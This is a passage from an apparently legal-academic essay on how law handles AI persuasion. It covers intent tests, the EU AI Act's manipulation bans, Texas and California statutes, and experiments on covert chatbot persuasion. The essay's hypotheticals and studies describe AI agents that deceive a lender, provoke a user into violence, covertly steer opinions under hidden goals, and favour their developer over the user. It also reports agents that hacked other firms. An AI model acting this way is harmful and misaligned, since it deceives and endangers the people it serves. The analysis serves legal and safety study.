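Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI systems have intentions. Ayres and Balkin made that claim only about the programs of 2024, and it may not hold for later ones. According to Mukherjee and Chang, by 2026 a single instruction to a commercial developer tool could set a team of agents to work on research and code. However, Ayres and Balkin's main argument does not depend on the claim. They think courts require proof of a subjective mental state chiefly to protect human freedom, and an AI system does not gain that kind of freedom just by planning further ahead.

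### Testing whether an effect was intended

Computer scientists have tried to define intention more precisely. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he could have had the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway.

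The same test works on Frank's case with invented numbers. In this example, the agent values only the money it brings in, and it could have asked Frank openly to lend $8,000 to a struggling shop. Frank has a 60% chance of paying if he believes in the warehouse and a 10% chance if he doesn't. If he pays, he won't be able to repair his roof.

| What the agent does | Guaranteed outcome | Chance that Frank pays | Expected takings |
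|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the warehouse | None | 60% | $4,800 |
| Asks openly for a loan | None | 10% | $800 |
| Asks openly for a loan | Frank believes in the warehouse | 60% | $4,800 |
| Asks openly for a loan | Frank cannot repair his roof | 10% | $800 |

If Frank were going to believe in the warehouse anyway, the open request would be worth as much as the lie, so the agent intended him to believe in it. If the roof were going to stay broken anyway, the open request would still be worth only $800, so the agent did not intend that harm. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also raise the request's value to $4,800, but Ward and colleagues leave out any outcome that isn't needed for the comparison, and the belief is enough by itself. The test uses what the agent itself believes about the world. An agent that had confused Dana's shop with the company that owned a warehouse would not have intended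 to give Frank a false belief.

In English criminal law, a jury may find that someone intended a virtually certain side effect even if he did not want it, as with the mushroom seller who only wanted the sale. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to cause harm as this kind of side effect than to aim at it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) expands tests like Ward and colleagues' to cover known side effects, without requiring anyone to know what the system values.

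The exact wording of such a rule matters. When the agent wrote to Frank, there was only a 60% chance that he would be unable to repair his roof, which is far from a virtual certainty. But the harm was certain if the plan worked, and Ashton quotes a 1993 Law Commission formula that covers side effects of this kind.

It is hard to establish what an AI system believes, so Ward and colleagues also offer a version of the test that needs only its behaviour. An investigator changes the situation and sees whether the system acts differently. When a user told OpenAI's GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. According to the test, the model had intended him to get an ambulance. Unlike a human swindler,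 the agent in Frank's case could be run again on a copy of the conversation in which Frank has already paid, and an expert could see whether it still mentions the warehouse.

The behavioural test can also give absurd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but the test, taken literally, implies that the model had intended to teach him. An expert would have to try many variations to rule out other explanations for a change in behaviour, and the developer would need to have kept the version of the agent that wrote to Frank.

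### California's AB 316

In California, a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent's own decision to lie broke the chain of causation between the developer and Frank. The statute that bars this defence, known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. As Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* sets out, these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

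The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that no defendant was known to have won with this defence when the bill was before the state senate. Its example of a failed attempt is Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. Two business groups feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

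Developers still have other defenses under AB 316. A company cannot argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and a jury may not see much difference. In a case about a suicide or a shooting, for example, it can also argue that the persuaded person made the final choice and that this choice broke the chain of causation. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, including intention where the claim requires it. The statute would therefore help Frank only if he had a claim that did not require the developer to have intended fraud, such as negligence under Ramakrishnan's new duty.

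### Which rules can do without intention

Some rules on persuasion would hardly change if courts stopped looking for intention. Under others, courts use intention to separate harmful persuasion from ordinary speech or trading.

| Rule | What proof of intention or knowledge adds | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Undue influence (England) | Little, once there is trust and a suspicious transaction | Almost the whole rule |
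| Misleading conduct (Australia) | Nothing | The whole rule |
| False market signals (EU) | Nothing | The whole rule |
| Deceit (England and US) | Separates lies from honest mistakes | Claims for careless or innocent misstatements |
| Spoofing (US) | Separates decoys from orders that a trader cancels for good reason | A ban that could catch honest traders |
| Incitement (US) | Separates calls for violence from arguments that a listener takes too far | Imminence and likelihood |
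| Solicitation (US) | Separates requests from careless remarks | A ban on words that might encourage a crime |

Design-defect claims can also succeed without intent, because they concern the safety of the product. Solicitation is the hardest to apply without intent, because it covers requests that nobody acted on. Such requests often cause no harm, so without the aim of bringing about a crime there is very little to condemn.

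Intention also matters when an attempt is unlikely to succeed. Ashton discusses an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he intended the killing, however poor the odds. If an AI agent tries to talk a contented engineer into poisoning a reservoir, it will almost certainly fail. A court might therefore find that the poisoning was not a foreseeable consequence, in which case Ayres and Balkin's presumption would not apply. A human who seriously made the same request could be charged with solicitation even if the engineer refused.

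## Laws written for AI influence

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules for AI systems that influence people, mostly by adapting existing legal concepts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 considers both the persuader's methods, as the law of undue influence does, and their effects, as EU market manipulation law does. Texas requires intent, as the law of solicitation does. California and New York largely avoided defining wrongful influence and instead told companies what precautions to take.

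### What Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain what a regulator must show. Someone must have sold, supplied or used the AI system, which will rarely be in doubt. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These must have the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

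A subliminal technique might be an image shown too briefly to notice. The guidelines' examples of manipulation include background sounds that make users anxious and messages tailored to one person's weaknesses. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam is deceptive. Manipulation can be open, since people may notice an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist it. A regulator could therefore call a chatbot manipulative if it wore down an elderly woman with nightly nagging, even if she knew what it was doing.

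The European Commission interprets the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques to include those that no human intended, such as techniques a system learned from its training data or from training that rewarded it for pleasing people. "Merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions against serious harm. The Commission's guidelines do not explain how to distinguish a learned technique from an incidental one, so whether the ban applies will depend largely on the provider's precautions.

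The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that is meant to keep users healthy but pushes some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the company could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and it took no adequate measures, it has broken the law despite its good intentions. The ban therefore works much like negligence when manipulation is unintended. Similarly, under the guidelines, a chatbot that makes things up may escape the ban if its provider warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

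A regulator can ask whether a technique was likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the group that the system affects, and does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The European Commission took this approach from a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. If a chatbot adapts its messages to each user, the regulator can consider a particular person instead, since an average user may be the wrong measure. A provider is not responsible for harm from outside causes that it could neither control nor foresee, such as depression caused by events in a user's private life. But people often tell a chatbot about such events, which would make it harder for the provider to say that it could not have known.

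The EU's ban requires significant harm, so it leaves much manipulation lawful and does not create a general right against manipulation. Bruises are normally too minor to count, although small psychological harms can add up over time, and the threshold is lower for children. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit, which is outside the ban because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. A companion app may be designed to be engaging, provided it is not likely to make users unhealthily dependent or seriously harm them in some other way.

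Lawful persuasion is also outside the ban. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes it as influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The Commission adds that persuasion serves the interests of both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Who benefits is a weak test by itself, because an honest salesman can profit from a purchase the customer regrets, and a chatbot can manipulate someone for what its developer believes is that person's own good.

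### Exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The requirements for distortion of behaviour and significant harm are the same as in Article 5(1)(a), but the regulator does not have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The reasoning is that children, for example, already have less of that ability. In one example from the guidelines, an AI toy rewards a child with praise and digital prizes for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects.

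Poverty and temporary unemployment or debt can count as vulnerabilities, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. Suppose Walter, the widower who paid £60,000 for a lifetime membership of his companion app, lived in an EU country. The regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) if the app had exploited his failing memory. If it had exploited only his loneliness, the regulator would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and identify a manipulative or deceptive technique.

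### Enforcement in 2026

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These are the heaviest fines in the Act, and the European Commission concludes that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly. National authorities were originally going to enforce the bans against companies, but an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave part of this work to the AI Office in Brussels. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, only the Office can supervise a system whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, except in some sectors such as policing and finance. The Office would therefore handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while a national authority would handle one about a small companion app that another company built on OpenAI's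 model.

The Omnibus also added bans to Article 5, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have little to do with persuasion, but their test for providers could be useful elsewhere. A provider breaks the law if it offers a system for the purpose of generating such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result of how the system works and adequate safeguards are missing. A tester can check reproducibility by entering the same requests many times and counting how often such images appear. It is much less clear how anyone would test whether a technique is "purposefully manipulative".

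Other EU rules apply to the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The systemic risks these rules address include "harmful manipulation", cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

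The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the same risk. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce it in their most capable models. The code mainly addresses systems that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It therefore fits a persuasion campaign aimed at millions of voters better than it fits one teenager's conversations. Unlike Article 5, it also calls for looking at a model's capabilities before anyone has used it on the public.

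On 31 August, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of digital services under stricter scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The AI Act's first enforcement test, as described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), does not involve persuasion. The AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this, as Constantin explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

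### Harm from many small conversations

Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that Article 5 is poorly suited to the way chatbots influence people. A chatbot that mirrors a user's mood can deepen his despair over weeks or months, through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook applies the Act to the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of talking to a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blamed the chatbot, which had encouraged him to die and meet it in heaven.

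Krook sees two main obstacles to treating this as a breach. One is the word "purposefully", which he considers an exceptionally high bar. The company wanted an engaging product, and a user's death does not serve that aim. The other is causation, because the man was already in despair and his death would be difficult to attribute to the chatbot alone.

The objection about purpose is now much weaker. Krook relied partly on a 2023 draft of the Act, and the European Commission does not read the Act as requiring anyone to have intended manipulation. In its guidelines, the Commission also recognises that psychological harm can accumulate, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

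Causation is still hard to prove, but less so than in a homicide trial, because a regulator needs only a plausible link between the technique and the harm, and the chatbot does not have to be the only cause. Identifying a technique may be harder. In the guidelines' examples, chatbots exploit, push or deceive people. A chatbot that agrees with a miserable man every night does none of these in any single message, and a regulator that must interpret the ban narrowly may hesitate to treat agreement as manipulation.

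### Texas bans an aim

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, takes almost the opposite approach. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. It covers any method of persuasion, including honest argument, and applies even if nobody is persuaded or harmed.

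The law requires intent, which excludes most of the cases that have reached American courts, since the families suing OpenAI do not generally claim that it wanted users to die. Other provisions narrow the law further. Only the state attorney general, not victims, can sue under it. The attorney general must first give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company corrects the problem in that time. A developer is not liable merely because somebody else used its system in a forbidden way. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not.

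One of the defences is sensible. A company is not liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave. This reduces companies' incentive to avoid looking for dangers in their own products, an incentive that worried Ramakrishnan.

The Texas Legislature's bill originally also had a section on manipulation that circumvents informed decision-making, which would have forbidden AI systems to intentionally use deceptive trade practices. The final law omits that section. The sponsor had already given up an earlier bill modelled on Colorado's stricter AI law, and free-market groups still urged the governor to veto the new one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025).

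Texas's ban on encouraging self-harm may also face a First Amendment challenge, like the one that removed similar words from Minnesota's suicide statute. Texas courts are not bound by the Minnesota decision, and the Texas law concerns companies' products, not advice between friends. The law also bars any interpretation that restricts free speech. A court could use that provision to read "encourage" narrowly, but the law would then cover even less.

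### Precautions in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which regulates companion chatbots, came into force on the same day as the Texas law. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not to bots that only handle customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be under 18 that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

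New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out similar duties. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and must remind users of all ages at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human. But the law covers only systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. A company might avoid the law by stopping its chatbot from asking such questions.

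The two states differ most in who can enforce the rules. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, which goes to a suicide prevention fund. In California an injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They must show that the violation caused the injury. (A separate California statute, AB 316, stops the company from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.)

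| Rule | Technique | Mental state | Causation | Harm | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | None, if the effect is enough | Plausible link from technique to decision to harm | Significant, actual or reasonably likely | AI Office or national authority |
| EU: Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | None, if the effect is enough | Plausible link from exploitation to behaviour to harm | Significant, actual or reasonably likely | AI Office or national authority |
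| Texas: HB 149 | Any | Intention to incite or encourage | None | None | Attorney general |
| California: SB 243 | Not relevant: the operator must take precautions | None, except knowledge that a user is a minor for some duties | The violation must have caused the claimant's injury | Injury to the claimant | Injured person |
| New York: companion law | Not relevant: the operator must take precautions | None | None | None | Attorney general |

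Rules about precautions are much easier to enforce than rules about manipulation. An inspector can type a message that expresses suicidal thoughts and see whether a helpline number appears, without deciding whether anyone's autonomy was impaired. But a company can follow the procedure while its product keeps doing harm. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to crisis resources. California's requirement to prevent harmful content demands more than a referral, but the statute leaves most of the protocol's details to the operator.

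Reminders that a chatbot is not human may also achieve little. Krook cites a study in which some users still believed a chatbot was a person even after it was labeled as a chatbot, and says there is growing evidence that such labels can increase users' trust. Users who believe the label can still become attached to the chatbot.

### One conversation under two laws

Callum, 34, has fallen out with his brother Ross over their late mother's house, and he talks about it every night to a companion chatbot. Its developer trained it to keep users talking, and it has learned that people who feel wronged stay longer. It tells Callum, falsely, that it has analysed hundreds of inheritance disputes and that brothers who behave like Ross are nearly always hiding money. When he thinks of phoning Ross, it warns him that Ross will trick him again. After four months, Callum types that he feels like going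 round and hitting Ross. The chatbot replies that Ross deserves it, and Callum goes and breaks his brother's jaw.

If this happens in Dublin, the developer has probably broken Article 5(1)(a). The invented research is a deceptive technique, even though nobody at the company told the chatbot to use it, and a broken jaw is a significant harm. It doesn't matter that Ross never used the chatbot. The developer could argue that Callum was already angry and would have hit Ross anyway, but the regulator could point to four months of messages in which the chatbot made his suspicions worse. A better defence would be that the company had tested for this behaviour and built reasonable safeguards against it. Ross would receive none of the fine and would have to sue under other law for compensation.

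If it happens in Dallas, the developer has probably not broken the Texas law. The chatbot's last reply encouraged Callum to harm another person, which is what the law describes. But the attorney general would have to show that the company had developed or deployed the chatbot in a way that intentionally aimed at violence, and the company was aiming at longer conversations. The case would be stronger if managers had read similar transcripts and changed nothing, but even then they might only have tolerated the violence rather than aimed at it.

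The Texas law can also cover cases that Article 5(1)(a) might not. Suppose an extremist group releases a chatbot that openly states who built it and why. The chatbot uses accurate facts and no tricks to try to persuade users to burn down an animal-testing laboratory. The group breaks the Texas law by deploying the chatbot, even if no user is persuaded. Article 5(1)(a) might not apply, because under the guidelines incitement to crime is a serious enough harm, but a manipulative or deceptive technique is still required. An EU country would then have to rely on its ordinary criminal law against incitement.

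### Whether AI needs its own law

The extremist group's case suggests that older law can already deal with some harmful AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that the general law of torts, contracts and crimes is usually enough to deal with new technology, because "Fraud is still fraud", whatever tool the swindler uses. He describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it and then legislate against it.

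Dickinson thinks laws aimed at a particular technology have several drawbacks. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, and their mistakes are hard to correct later. Large companies have the most to gain from influencing the rules, and can shape them to keep smaller competitors out. Officials may also enforce the rules selectively. Judges, by contrast, develop general law gradually, as real disputes reach them.

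Recent experience partly supports him. The EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Texas gave one elected official sole power to bring cases. France's 2024 offence of psychological subjection shows that a legislature can address manipulation without mentioning AI.

One argument for AI-specific laws is that general law often requires a guilty person, and an AI system may manipulate people without one. England's offences of encouraging suicide and self-harm require intention, and the French offence assumes a persuader who deliberately puts someone in a state of subjection, so neither would easily cover Callum's chatbot. The European Commission adds that Article 5 protects people outside commercial settings, where consumer law does not apply, and can cover harmful practices that are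 not crimes. Article 5 also lets a regulator keep a dangerous system off the market, whereas courts usually award damages only after someone has been hurt.

Gradual development by judges also depends on cases reaching judgment. Megan Garcia's case settled before any appeal court could review it. If companies keep settling the most serious cases, courts may take many years to produce the clear rules that Dickinson expects.

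His argument is more persuasive against the Texas law than against the EU's. A company that deliberately built a chatbot to incite murder would already face prosecution for solicitation or a similar crime, so HB 149 adds little except a civil penalty. Article 5 fills a gap, partly with a test from general consumer law. Legislators can also use both kinds of law. California's companion law expressly leaves every other legal duty in place, so a family can sue over a missing crisis protocol and a defective design in the same case.

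## Which legal tests could limit what an AI does

Courts usually rule on persuasion after it has done damage, when they can examine the persuader's messages and the victim's losses. A developer has to decide in advance what its system may say to millions of people, without knowing which of them will act on it. Some legal tests are poorly suited to that decision because they depend on facts known only afterward, such as whether a listener relied on a lie.

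### What a ban on direct harm leaves open

The simplest rule would forbid an AI system to harm people. D’Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a system could follow this rule and still lead people into disaster. He examines AI guided by deontology, a family of moral theories that judge some acts wrong even when they would have good results. Many deontologists believe the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.

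An AI that applied this principle strictly might conclude that people should stop having children. Everyone who is born will feel both pleasure and pain, and in most lives the pleasure doesn't vastly outweigh the pain, so creating a person would be wrong. On the most popular view, moral rules govern each agent's own conduct, so the AI presumably could not kill people to prevent births. But it might still prefer that nobody broke the rule, and D'Alessandro thinks honest argument is permissible on any version of the theory. The AI might need to convince only a few leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else.

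This scenario is far-fetched, but the same loophole exists for any outcome that a system favours but is not allowed to bring about itself. A ban on manipulation would narrow the loophole, but D'Alessandro doubts that it is easy to draw a principled line between manipulation and rational persuasion backed by great skill and detailed knowledge of the listener. Honest arguments can also lead to harm without any manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

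Some philosophers would defend the gap. In 1981 Alan Gewirth imagined terrorists who threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse and that only the terrorists would be responsible for the deaths that followed. He relied on the principle of the intervening action, which holds that one person's moral responsibility for a harm ends if somebody else, who knows the relevant circumstances, then produces it intentionally or recklessly. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of class notes, quotes the principle in full.

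Like the English rule in *Kennedy*, this principle would excuse an AI system that talked a well-informed man into arson. But Abrams's position is very different from a persuader's, because he wants the city to survive and is refusing to commit an atrocity, whereas a persuader is trying to get the other person to act. Even for people like Abrams, the principle may excuse too much. One objection, from Pomona College, is that it applies whether or not anyone's rights are at stake. If the terrorists had demanded only that Abrams take off his hat, the principle would still clear him of responsibility for refusing, but most people would blame him.

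Gewirth's argument also contains a better model for a limit on AI. He was defending the right of innocent people not to become "the intended victims of a homicidal project". An AI system that recruited a killer would arguably violate that right by starting the project, even if someone else carried out the killing.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes building absolute prohibitions of this kind into advanced systems. People may not know what goals such a system has, so it would be safer if it refused to use some means for any goal. D'Alessandro points out that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a system forbidden to take any such chance could do nothing. If the ban applied only above a certain probability, the cut-off would be arbitrary, and the system would have no guidance when every option exceeded it. A developer can avoid much of this problem by banning a kind of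 statement, such as a request to commit a crime, instead of a result, as many legal doctrines on persuasion already do.

### Nine tests compared

A good rule for an AI system would let a reviewer judge a message before anyone acts on it, without having to prove a state of mind the system may not have. It would also apply when nobody can identify a victim, cover true statements that manipulate people, and permit ordinary argument. The table scores nine tests on these points under current law.

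| Test | Usable before the act? | Needs intent? | Needs a named victim? | Catches true but manipulative statements? | Catches slow mass influence? | Blocks legitimate persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening acts (England) | No | No | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Encouraging self-harm (England) | Yes | Yes | No | If they encourage self-harm | No | Rarely |
| Solicitation (*Model Penal Code*) | Yes | Yes | No | If they request a crime | No | Rarely |
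| Incitement (US) | Partly | Yes | No | If they urge imminent crime | No | Very rarely |
| Undue influence (England) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Deceit (England) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Half-truths only | No | Rarely |
| Misleading conduct (Australia) | Yes | No | No | If the overall impression is false | If it misleads | Rarely |
| False market signals (EU) | Yes | No | No | If the signal is false | If the signal is false | Sometimes |
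| Harmful manipulation (EU AI Act) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Doubtful | Sometimes |

Before an AI makes a statement, a reviewer can apply part of the deceit test by checking whether the statement is false, but the test also requires reliance and loss, which come later. For incitement, the reviewer would have to predict how likely the listener is to act. Undue influence concerns a completed transaction, although a developer can apply its requirement of independent advice before anyone transfers money.

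The rules on undue influence can block legitimate persuasion by cancelling a gift that the giver really wanted to make. The EU's rule on market signals can apply to an honest trader whose orders unintentionally mislead people. The AI Act is vague enough that a cautious developer might remove every appeal to emotion to be sure of avoiding "manipulative" techniques.

Australia's ban on misleading conduct and the EU's ban on false market signals are attractive models for AI because neither requires intent or a named victim. But both apply only when there is a false impression. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the nine tests that requires neither intent nor a victim and clearly covers manipulation that misleads nobody. To apply it, a reviewer has to decide what counts as manipulation.

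### Four cases

The strengths and weaknesses of these tests are easier to see in particular cases:

- **(a)** A system urges a user to burn down an electricity substation tomorrow.
- **(b)** A system leads a user who depends on it to give away her savings, using only true statements.
- **(c)** A system spreads a false rumour to start a run on a bank.
- **(d)** Over several months, a system shifts the opinions of ten million users by one percentage point, using true but selected facts.

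The next table shows which tests would cover each case if a developer replaced any intent requirement with an objective standard, such as how a reasonable reader would understand the system's messages.

| Test | (a) Substation | (b) Savings | (c) Bank run | (d) Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening acts | Excuses the system | May excuse it | Does not excuse it | Excuses the system |
| Encouraging self-harm | No | No | No | No |
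| Solicitation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incitement | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Undue influence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deceit | No | No | Poor fit | No |
| Misleading conduct | No | No, unless a half-truth misled her | Yes, in trade | No, unless the selection misleads, in trade |
| False market signals | No | No | Yes, if the bank has traded shares or bonds | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Only with a manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |

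A rule based on solicitation would clearly cover the substation message. The system would break the rule by sending it, even if the user dismissed it. A rule based on incitement might not cover the message, because incitement requires imminent danger and the fire is a day away. The US Supreme Court has protected a vague threat to act "later", but it has never set the number of hours after which danger is no longer imminent.

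For the savings case, suppose that Ruth, 71, consults an AI assistant about all her financial decisions. Every evening it tells her about children whom a medical charity has saved, and she eventually gives the charity £80,000, nearly everything she has. Nobody has lied or committed a crime, but a court could still presume undue influence, as it could for Walter, who paid £60,000 to his companion app. Independent advice would work as a safeguard here too, and it would leave Ruth free to make the gift.

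The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, could supply a rule that applies earlier in the conversation. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one for $425 but buys another for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the client's benefit. The duty doesn't depend on a lie, so it would cover Ruth's assistant if its developer earned a commission from the charity. The duty would be less helpful if nobody gained anything and the assistant had simply learned that moving stories keep her talking.

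The tort of deceit fits the bank run badly, because a depositor who believed the rumour and withdrew her money may have lost nothing, while the bank lost a great deal without believing it. The EU's rule on market signals would work better for a bank with listed shares, because the rumour would distort their price, but it would not protect a small savings bank that has issued no shares or bonds to the public. A simple ban on false statements covers both banks, and a reviewer could apply it to the first message.

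Even under that ban, the system could start a bank run by accurately telling every customer that others were queueing to withdraw their money.

The last case is the hardest. If the one percentage point consists of people who switched sides, the system has changed 100,000 people's minds. If all of them voted in a referendum, the margin would change by 200,000 votes. Yet nobody has committed a crime, made a gift or heard anything false, and it would be difficult to find a user who has suffered significant harm.

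### How far an AI can shift opinion

The best evidence on covert influence comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views whenever the conversation turned to universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

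Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, and on that measure the covert effect was 1 percentage point and the open effect was 21. The margin of error on the covert effect ran from –1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result is consistent with a one-point shift or with none.

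Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely attempted it. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Its arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more likely to change their minds.

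Once a persuasive conversation begins, AI can be more effective than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinion 4.6 points further than they did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

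The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. These are correlations, but they suggest that a system restricted to true statements could remain very persuasive if it had enough of them. A truthfulness rule would therefore do little about case (d).

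When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation could therefore matter a great deal in the last week of an election campaign but little if it took place months earlier.

Together, the experiments make case (d) less alarming than the number of users suggests, at least when a company only adds a discreet instruction to its chatbot. Velez and colleagues found that people noticed even their restrained version, rated the chatbot as more biased, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would detect either more easily. The experiment did not test a model trained to be more persuasive.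 It also covered a subject on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier, so the effect on abortion or immigration might be even smaller.

### Testing for manipulation before release

Article 5 and the law of undue influence both cover manipulation with true statements, but a developer needs a way to measure it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side.

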